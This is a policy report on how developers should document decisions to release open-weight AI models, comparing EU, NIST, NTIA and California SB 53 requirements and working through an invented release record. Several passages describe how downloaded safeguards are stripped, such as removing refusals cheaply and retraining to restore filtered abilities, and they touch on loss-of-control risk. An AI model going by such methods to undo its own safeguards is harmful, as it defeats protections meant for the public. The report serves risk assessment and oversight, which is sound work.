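Under the EU AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 that explains how to do this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Developers that do not sign the Code must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

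Signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's policy covers nearly the same four. The list doesn't include voice-cloning fraud, the main worry about VibeVoice, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

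The report has to contain:

- a description of the model, its versions, and how it differs from the developer's other models
- the risks, with estimates, uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model
- the results of all relevant tests and the methods behind them, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
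- the safeguards and their limitations
- reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none
- the reasons for going ahead
- technical advances that change the wider risk, such as a much more efficient design

The random samples guard against selective evidence. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it published hand-picked samples, and readers could not tell how typical they were.

In the Model Report, a developer that decides to go ahead must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. It must also list foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification and describe how it made the decision. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss study, it asked OpenAI for much of this information. OpenAI replied that it followed a holistic process, which would not be a sufficient answer in a Model Report.

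The list of conditions is especially useful. A developer that had left virology data out of training might write that its justification fails if someone restores the model's virology ability for less than $10,000. If that happened to an open-weight model, the developer could not withdraw it, but could still warn defenders and avoid relying on the same safeguard again.

Signatories also have to choose safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they distribute the model. A developer that publishes weights therefore cannot justify the release with filters that run only on its own servers.

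**Comparison with other models.** A signatory can do less testing if its model is no riskier than a suitable reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the signatory must know the reference model well. Unlike DeepSeek's similar L1 tier, this rule also requires that the signatory have no reason to think the reference model's own risks are unacceptable. A competitor's reckless release should therefore not automatically become the new standard.

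The AI Office receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market, with nothing removed unless national security law requires it. The developer does not need the office's approval to release the model. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. This delay is reasonable for a hosted model, but with open weights, thousands of people could download the model before regulators saw the test results.

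The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that the justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or a major change to the model. It normally reviews the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Each update needs a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed. Microsoft's rewritten notice about VibeVoice would not meet these requirements because it kept its original date.

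The public may see only a summary of the Model Report's risk assessment and safeguards, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can leave out commercially sensitive information and details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. An outside researcher may therefore learn little more from a Model Report than from a good model card, although the regulator learns far more.

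### Which open-weight developers have signed

The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included several companies that publish weights, among them Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were not on the list.

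The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report only for models that pose systemic risk, so OpenAI's signature does not by itself mean that it must submit one for gpt-oss. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the AI Act. If it offered a systemic-risk model in the EU, it would have to give the AI Office equivalent evidence, though it could choose a different format.

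### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

NIST, the US standards agency, has written the most detailed American guidance on documenting misuse risk, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It published a first draft in July 2024 and a longer second draft in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary and applies to models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten public safety, which excludes smaller models such as VibeVoice and ESM3-open.

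In the second draft, NIST suggests that developers document the following before deployment:

| Subject | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Similar models | Which existing models it used for comparison, and how it expects the new one to differ |
| Threats | Who might misuse the model, for what, through which steps, and why the list is complete enough |
| Risk | An assessment of each threat, and how earlier predictions compared with what happened |
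| Plans | How it chooses safeguards, and what it will do if they prove inadequate |
| Security | Evidence on whether outsiders could obtain the model without permission |
| Capability tests | Tasks, results, limitations, and enough detail for someone to repeat the tests |
| Attacks on safeguards | The testers' goal, expertise, resources, time and level of access, and what they achieved |
| Deployment | The level of access, the remaining risk, and the basis for judging it acceptable |

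Comparing earlier predictions with what developers found after release would make risk assessments easier to trust. If a developer had predicted widespread phishing after its last release and found little, it could examine whether the prediction was wrong or the search for misuse was poor. NIST recognises that a developer may lack the evidence to do this.

NIST also expects developers to assess marginal risk against the models and tools attackers already have. Testers should bring out a model's full abilities, including by fine-tuning it. If an attacker could spend more time or money than the testers did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the results. The developer should also consider a safety margin, with a larger margin when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain.

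NIST suggests that developers offer a model through an API before releasing its weights, to learn about its effects. Developers that cannot reduce access after misuse should at least plan how the misuse will affect later releases.

NIST's second draft is weaker than its first on limits. In 2024 NIST asked developers to identify a level of misuse risk they considered unacceptable and to document the thresholds. In the 2025 draft it replaced that practice with one about matching safeguards to capabilities. NIST still asks developers to explain why a deployment is within their risk tolerance, but it no longer lists the thresholds as a separate item to document. As with DeepSeek's policy, someone reading the resulting record might never learn where the limit was.

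NIST also dropped its advice that people who receive information about a developer's risk management be independent and free to disclose problems publicly. That advice would have strengthened outside reviews like METR's, which OpenAI had to approve before publication.

NIST does not appear to have finalised the guidance. Its AI centre's list of updates, which runs to late November 2026, includes the second draft and later work on testing but no final version. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that NIST had cited as one basis for the guidance.

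NIST has since concentrated on how to measure AI systems. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives draft advice on automated tests. On 24 November 2026, NIST asked for comments by 22 February 2027 on another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that US agencies now write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" under an executive order. Uplift is the extra help people get from a model, so better ways to measure it could improve the evidence on marginal risk.

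### Mozilla's objection

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that NIST had written the first draft for companies that control their models centrally. In open-source projects, people copy a model, modify it and combine it with other components, and the original developer cannot see what they do. Mozilla considered NIST's objectives on theft, deployment and monitoring "fundamentally misaligned" with this way of working. It also worried that small laboratories and volunteer projects would lack the resources to follow the same procedures as large companies.

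The objection is strongest on monitoring, since nobody can watch private copies of a model. NIST had already told developers in the first draft that publishing weights would limit their ability to monitor misuse and respond to it. The objection is weaker on the decision to release, because a person or group has to upload the model before others can modify it, and they can record why they did.

Mozilla raised the harder case of a project that makes its code and weights public throughout development. Such a project may have no single moment of release. It could write its record before training starts, using forecasts instead of test results, and decide in advance what finding would make it stop publishing new versions.

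NIST adopted several changes that Mozilla had requested.

| Mozilla's request | NIST's second draft |
|---|---|
| Replace the term "model theft" | NIST wrote "unauthorized access" and applied the objective only where necessary |
| Recognise open-source repositories as a way to distribute models | NIST added them to its definition |
| Judge marginal risk, not absolute risk | NIST put marginal risk in the scope of the guidance |
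| Separate the responsibilities of different groups | NIST added a section on eight groups, including hosting sites and people who adapt models |
| Set lighter requirements for small developers | NIST created no tiers, but accepted that practices may vary with size and resources |
| Define "gradients of access", with the risks of each step | NIST did not add a scale of this kind |

Mozilla was not solely responsible for the changes in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. In the document, NIST thanked more than 70 experts for their comments without naming Mozilla. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations too.

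Mozilla also suggested defining misuse as a violation of the model's licence or terms, and NIST was right not to adopt this. Under that definition, a criminal who cloned a voice with VibeVoice might not have misused the model, because its licence is permissive.

### NTIA's plan for monitoring open models

*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of a July 2024 NTIA report, compared three options for government policy on open weights: restricting access to weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions could have included compulsory staged release or government approval of licences.

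The NTIA recommended monitoring because it did not find enough evidence to justify general restrictions at the time. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators for each risk, and act if the risk became too high. The evidence could come from developers, independent auditors and the government's own research. The report's monitoring template is for officials who track these risks over time, so it cannot replace a developer's account of one decision.

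Monitoring would work better if developers kept comparable records. To tell whether open models are becoming more dangerous, officials need results from similar tests, each with a date and a baseline. But the NTIA warned that compulsory disclosure could be costly for small companies and expose business secrets. It also noted that people were making sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models far below the minimum size in the official definition of a dual-use model. Monitoring only the largest models would miss these smaller ones.

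Federal policy has since moved closer to the third option. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged open-weight models and asked the NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt them.

### California's transparency report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report on their website by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Letting other people copy or modify a model counts as deployment, so the rule covers open-weight releases.

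Every such developer must publish the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results
- how far outside evaluators took part
- what else it did to follow its own published safety framework

Catastrophic risk means a serious risk of one incident killing or badly injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. Most fraud, harassment and disinformation fall outside this definition.

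A company may remove information from its report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This arrangement resembles the public summary and confidential annex that would have suited the speech models.

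SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company therefore has more reason to be careful in this report than in an ordinary blog post. But it can comply without explaining why it published the weights instead of offering an API.

Under SB 53, developers do not have to count a risk that comes from information already public in a similar form, but the source must be something other than a foundation model, the broad type of model the law regulates. A company can therefore exclude a risk because the information is in a textbook, but not merely because a competitor's open model gives the same answer. This limits a common argument for open release, one that was central to Thinking Machines' case for Inkling.

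Inkling would not need a report, since its estimated training computation is about a ninth of the threshold, and gpt-oss-120b is further below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions each year, starting by January 2027. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

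A developer subject to both sets of rules can reuse some of its work for one when complying with the other. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on the EU Code and SB 53 to show what a single company-wide framework could look like, including what goes in model reports and when to update them.

### The requirements compared

The table leaves out the NTIA's report, which is a plan for government monitoring.

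| | EU Article 53 documentation | EU Model Report | NIST second draft | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with an open-source exemption | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Voluntary draft | Binding |
| Misuse risk | Not required | Systemic risks | Each identified threat | Summary of catastrophic risks, from large developers |
| Comparison with existing models | Not required | The developer's own models; others optional | Recommended | Not required |
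| Reproduction cost | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Reasons for the decision | Design choices only | Detailed justification | Basis for accepting the risk | Not required |
| Named approver | Not required | Not required; describes how the company decided | Not required | Not required |
| Updates | Kept current | When the justification weakens; usually every six months for top models | Regularly, such as with each major version | With each new or substantially modified model |
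| Publication | Regulators on request; some information to companies building on the model | Full report to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Public report recommended | Public, with redactions |

Reproduction cost is missing from all four. The EU documentation comes closest because it includes the amount of computation and the training time. With those figures and a price per chip-hour, an official could estimate the cost of one successful run, as in the calculation for GPT-2. The official would still have to add the other costs and check for cheaper ways to reproduce the model. Developers that use the open-source exemption do not even have to provide the amount of computation.

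NIST advises developers to compare a new model with existing tools, but that comparison covers only the present. Suppose no public model can do what a new one does, but three companies could each build an equivalent for $5 million within four months. The marginal risk on the day of release might be high, yet withholding the weights would gain only a short delay unless those companies also kept theirs private. A developer could follow NIST's advice closely without recording that other companies could soon build an equivalent.

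Regulators understandably concentrate on the danger of the model itself, because a low reproduction cost does not make a dangerous release safe, and a company could use it as an excuse. But without an estimate of that cost, neither the company nor the regulator can judge how much time withholding the model would give defenders.

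## The parts of a complete record, with a worked example

The table compares the cases against twelve parts of a complete release record. "Yes" means an outsider could use what the developer published, "Part" means something important is missing, and "No" means the developer published little or nothing. Where a column covers several cases, each entry reflects the best of them. The last column covers what DeepSeek's policy requires.

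| Part of the record | GPT-2 | Grover, CTRL, GPT-2 copies | OPT, LLaMA | Speech models | ESM3, Evo 2 | gpt-oss | Inkling | DeepSeek policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact artefacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rejected options | Part | Part | No | No | No | No | Part | Part |
| Attackers and misuse paths | Part | Part | No | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Part |
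| Tests without safeguards | Part | No | No | No | Part | Yes | Part | Part |
| Comparison models | Part | Part | Part | No | Part | Yes | Part | Yes |
| Reproduction cost and delay | Part | Part | Part | No | No | Part | No | No |
| Benefits | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | No |
| Uncertainty | Part | No | No | No | No | Part | Part | Yes |
| Safeguards that survive download | No | No | No | Part | Yes | Part | Part | Yes |
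| Approver and dissent | No | No | No | No | No | Part | No | Part |
| Conditions for a change | Part | Part | No | Part | No | No | No | Yes |
| Monitoring and review dates | Yes | Part | No | Part | No | No | No | No |

Every developer identified what it was releasing or withholding. None fully explained which options it had rejected, how much time and money a copy would take, or who approved the decision and who objected. Some of this information may be in internal memos.

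Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found similar gaps in a different sample. They took the most-downloaded 2025 model from each of ten organisations and checked its documentation for five kinds of technical safeguard. Six of the ten developers mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing a model that someone had tampered with, and none of the ten mentioned staged release. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have taken a precaution without documenting it.

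### Why entries are often thin

*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 developers about how they document generative models on open platforms. Only two of them built foundation models, and the interviews covered model cards and similar pages, not release decisions. But the reasons the developers gave probably apply to release records too.

Two of the developers had written careful sections on bias and limitations and got almost no useful response from readers. Another asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". Some left out details of their training data because they feared copyright claims or competitors. One team pasted the same disclaimer of liability into every card. Developers who wanted to report risks often had no training in testing for them. In one project, the organisation's ethics team helped write the section on risks.

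Unlike a model card, a release record has a definite reader, the person who approves the release, who can send back an empty section. It helps to give each part an owner who knows the subject, and to move sensitive details to a confidential annex. If nobody ran a test, the owner should write "not tested" and explain why, since a blank doesn't show whether the test was run.

### The artefacts and the options

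An adequate entry on artefacts lets a stranger check that they have the same files. It gives the model's name, version, licence and release date, and a hash of each file (a short code that changes if the file does). It also lists what the developers are publishing with the weights, such as training code, and what they are withholding. All the test results in the record should come from that version.

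The entry on options should cover at least withholding the model, an API, gated access, staged release and immediate open weights, with a sentence on why the developer rejected each option it didn't choose. *Beyond the Binary* also suggests verified-access programmes like those of biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to trusted users who meet security standards. Another of its suggestions is sandboxes, where researchers experiment with a model without handling its weights. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model between the user's device and the developer's server, but this slows the model down, and nobody knows how well it would stop attackers from reconstructing the private part.

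Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Tse and colleagues, three of whom worked there. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered an API, and finally published the weights. A complete entry would also state how long each stage lasted and what the partners found.

### Attackers and misuse paths

Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The last column below gives examples of how the choice of tier affects the tests.

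| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into existing services | Makes breakthroughs in AI methods | Whether testers only prompt the model or also retrain it |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery | Whether test participants are novices or specialists |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people | Whether several testers share the work over many sessions |
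| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | The tools and equipment testers may use |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The computing budget |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | How long the test lasts |

The money tiers draw on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000.

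Zhang describes two actors whose differences would be hidden by a label such as "moderately capable". One is a lone graduate microbiologist with a university laboratory, little money and several months. This person already knows the subject, so testers would learn little from a knowledge quiz about how much a model helps, and should look at planning instead. The other is a criminal group of five with good AI skills, between $50,000 and $1 million, and no more than a week. The group knows little about its targets, so testers should measure how quickly the model can supply that knowledge.

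Developers seldom describe attackers this precisely. Zhang read the safety policies of 12 companies and found that Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for weapons of mass destruction or hacking. Magic gave one of the most specific descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of people who might misuse an open model: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. An open release reaches all four, so the record should include at least a line on each. For the most worrying attacker, the model's developer should also list the steps from download to harm and mark the ones that the model makes easier.

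The developer should write and date this entry before testing begins. Otherwise, the developer could easily decide afterwards that the relevant attacker was the one the model failed to help. Zhang compares the dated entry to the plans that medical researchers and economists file before a trial.

### Tests, comparisons and safeguards

For each dangerous ability, the record should give three scores: one for the model as released, one with its refusals removed, and one after retraining to make it as capable as possible. It should list the number of attempts, the budget and the testing team for each score. The testers should also let the model use search and documents. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant text.

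Attackers can also merge two models, delete parts of one or store its weights less precisely, and any of these changes can weaken its safeguards. Testing every combination would cost too much, so the developer should list the ones it skipped.

The entry on comparison models lists their names, their versions and the date of the comparison. The developer should retrain them in the same way as its own model; OpenAI did not do this for gpt-oss. A second comparison, with the best open model available on a fixed earlier date, shows the cumulative risk. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in training data, training methods, architecture, tool use or form of release.

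Under safeguards, the developer should list only those present in a downloaded copy and include an estimate of the time and money needed to undo each one. Someone who did not design the safeguard should make the estimate. Designers often report that their methods withstand hostile training on thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues know of none that lasted more than several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked it. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The effect of removing a whole scientific field from the training data seems to last longer than that of removing a narrow topic or a tendency such as toxicity.

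### Reproduction cost and delay

An adequate entry gives a dated, itemised cost for the cheapest way to get the same ability, and the likely delay for each attacker. For example, Zhang's criminal group could afford a $150,000 retraining project but wouldn't spend four months on it.

### Benefits and expected harm

The benefits entry should identify who gains, roughly how much, and how much of that they would still get from a more restricted release. For example, a student who wants help with an essay can use an API, but a hospital that cannot send patient data to another company needs weights it can run itself.

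*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay from the EA Forum, puts such a judgement in figures. It concerns models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The author estimates that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, compared with a world in which only well-protected closed models have this ability. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

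1. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people.
2. Open weights would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%".
3. An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 takes about 0.33%, or deadlier pandemics, and the author doesn't show this step.
4. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths amount to $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

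The result changes in proportion to each assumption, and nobody can measure the added chance of a pandemic directly.

| Added yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 | $3 billion to $30 billion |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion |
| 0.33% | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 0.33%, cut to a third by filtering virology data | 33,000 | $33 billion to $330 billion |

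The last row uses the more hopeful of the author's two guesses about filtering.

The author doubts that the ordinary economic benefits are worth this much. But the author still thinks releasing such models probably does more good than harm, because outside researchers could use the weights to make later, far more powerful AI safer, and the public would become more aware of the danger. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

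The essay doesn't estimate how much open weights would lower that figure, but we can calculate the reduction needed to offset 100,000 deaths. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, and 100,000 is one part in 16,000 of that. To agree with the recommendation, someone who accepts the 20% needs to believe only that each year of open weights reduces it by that fraction. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely will reach the opposite conclusion from the same estimate of harm. The recommendation therefore depends mostly on the size of the benefit.

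Even so, the essay is a better record than most, because a reader can find the disputed number and replace it. The author also describes what would change the conclusion. If AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, open weights would add less. If models could greatly speed up AI research, publishing them would probably do more harm than good.

### Uncertainty, the decision and later reviews

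An adequate entry on uncertainty gives a range for each important number, the reason for the doubt and the evidence that would reduce it. Tse and colleagues note that estimates for open models should have wider ranges than those for hosted ones, because nobody knows how well the safeguards will last.

The decision entry gives the chosen option, the rule that led to it, the date and the approver's name. Objections should appear in the objector's own words, with a reply. The approver should write "no objections" only after asking each reviewer.

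Each condition for changing the decision needs a number, a deadline and an action. "We will reconsider if we see serious misuse" has none of these. After an open release, the action might be to warn defenders or withhold the next version. A decision to withhold also needs a review date.

For monitoring, the developer should record where it will look for misuse, how often, and what it would miss. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for altered copies on public sites and for misuse of similar hosted models, which may reveal what people are doing with private copies.

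### A complete record for an invented model

Juniper-20B is an invented language model that is good at finding flaws in software. Every number and quotation in this record is invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artefacts | Juniper-20B, version 1.0, with file hashes. The company will publish the weights and keep the training code and data private. |
| Options | **A:** open weights now. **B:** for three months, weights for 40 vetted security teams and an API for everyone else, then open weights. **C:** API only. The company rejected full withholding because an API with filters carries little risk. |
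| Main attacker | A criminal group of five with good AI skills, little knowledge of its targets, rented servers, $50,000 to $1 million and less than a week. |
| Other attackers | Ordinary users could run tools that the group shares. Skilled developers could remove the refusals. Professional and state teams already have better closed tools. |
| Misuse path | Download the model, remove its refusals, find a flaw in business software, write an exploit, demand a ransom. Juniper mainly speeds up writing the exploit. |
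| Tests | Juniper solved 6% of 1,000 exploit tasks as released, 29% without refusals and 38% after the company spent $60,000 on retraining. |
| Comparison | On 20 November 2026 the best open model solved 31% after the same retraining. The best one a year earlier solved 18%. Juniper is 7 points above the current best and 20 above last year's. |
| Safety margin | The red line is 55%. Juniper's highest plausible score is 47%: 38, plus 3 for sampling error and 6 for better tools. The margin is 8 points. |
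| Reproduction | Improving the best open model to Juniper's level would take $150,000 and four months. The criminal group would wait about eight months for a free equivalent. |
| Benefits | 10,000 small organisations that want to check their own code would save $1,000 a month each, or $10 million in total. An API would provide 30% of this, because most of them cannot send their code elsewhere. |
| Expected harm | Open weights would lead to five extra break-ins a month at $2 million each, or $10 million in total. An API with filters would cause $0.5 million. |
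| Uncertainty | The number of extra break-ins could be anywhere from 1 to 15 a month, because nobody knows how many groups would use Juniper. Data from incident investigators would narrow the range. |
| Safeguards in the weights | Refusals, which a contractor removed in an hour for $40. The company also left exploit collections out of the training data, but the $60,000 retraining made up for that. |
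| Decision | Option B. The chief executive approved it on 1 December 2026. |
| Dissent | Head of security: "Forty teams cannot protect everyone who uses this software." Reply: the teams will report flaws to the software's makers, who can send fixes to all their customers. |
| Conditions | Keep the API and withhold the weights if software makers have fixed less than 30% of the reported flaws by 22 February 2027, or if any new test raises the highest plausible score to 55%. Reconsider at once if a cheaper route to the same ability appears. |
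| Monitoring and review | The company will search hosting sites for altered copies and ask three incident-response firms for reports every month. It would miss most private use. It will review the decision on 22 February and then every six months. |

The company checks the red line first. Juniper is below it, so the company compares the options over the eight months until a free equivalent is likely. It assumes that under option B, software makers fix 60% of the relevant flaws before the weights become public. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

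| Option | Benefits | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open weights now | 8 × 10 = 80 | 8 × 10 = 80 | 0 |
| B: three months of restricted access | 3 × 3 + 5 × 10 = 59 | 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 10 × 0.4 = 21.5 | +37.5 |
| C: API only | 8 × 3 = 24 | 8 × 0.5 = 4 | +20 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to option A, because defenders would also find and fix some flaws after an immediate open release.

Option B is best by a comfortable margin, but only if the estimate of five break-ins a month is roughly right. Immediate release is better below about two a month, and the API is better above ten. The company's own range is 1 to 15, so its evidence doesn't rule out any of the three options. The chief executive should know this before signing, and might reasonably spend a few weeks collecting data from incident investigators.

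### How one changed entry alters the decision

Each row below changes one entry in Juniper's record and leaves the rest alone.

| Changed entry | Effect | New decision |
|---|---|---|
| A free dataset lets anyone bring the best open model up to Juniper's level in two days for $900 | Net value rises to about 77.5 for A and 59 for B | A: open weights now |
| An outside team retrains Juniper and scores 49%, not 38% | The highest plausible score becomes 58%, above the red line | C: API only |
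| Software makers fix 20% of the flaws, not 60% | Net value of B falls to 17.5, below 20 for C | C: API only |
| 80% of the benefits are available through the API, not 30% | Net value rises to 60 for C and 52.5 for B | C: API only |

The cheaper copy matters because it fits the criminal group's budget and time limit. The group could have the ability within a week, so releasing Juniper would add about a week of harm, or $2.5 million. Withholding Juniper would no longer prevent the break-ins, but the company should warn defenders about them. If the copy had cost $900 and taken four months to get, the group would still have waited for a free equivalent, and the decision would not have changed.

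The stronger score overrides the other calculations. The red line limits how dangerous a model the company will publish, so a model that crosses it is withheld even if its benefits are large or others could build a similar one at low cost. Because this score can decide the outcome, the retraining test deserves a generous budget. If the company had stopped after removing the refusals, it would have recorded 29% and concluded that Juniper was weaker than the best open model.

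### A short version for a small team

Few small teams could produce a record like Juniper's, and most don't need to. Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified tests for models well below the frontier. A small team can instead answer seven questions in an afternoon. The answers here are for a fictional model that three volunteers trained to transcribe Welsh speech.

| Question | Invented answer |
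|---|---|
| What are we publishing, and what else could we do? | Version 1.2 of the weights. We rejected a website because we can't afford to run one. |
| Who could misuse it, and how? | Someone with stolen recordings could search them faster. |
| What could that person use instead, and at what cost? | Two free models, as of 1 December 2026. Ours makes 9% errors and the better of the two makes 11%. |
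| What did we test? | Accuracy on 500 clips. The model has no refusals to remove. We did not test it on telephone calls because we had no recordings. |
| Who benefits, and would a restricted release be enough for them? | Local archives and deaf people. Many archives have to keep recordings on their own machines, so they need the weights. |
| Who decided, and did anyone object? | All three of us. One wanted to wait for the telephone test, but we thought the small gain in accuracy made it unnecessary. |
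| What would change our minds, and when will we check? | If we hear of the model being used for surveillance, we will not publish the more accurate version. We will check on 1 June 2027. |

The team should switch to the full record if its model beats every open model of similar size at a task that would be useful to a criminal. It should also switch if the team has restored an ability that the original developer deliberately removed, even if the model is small and the retraining was cheap.
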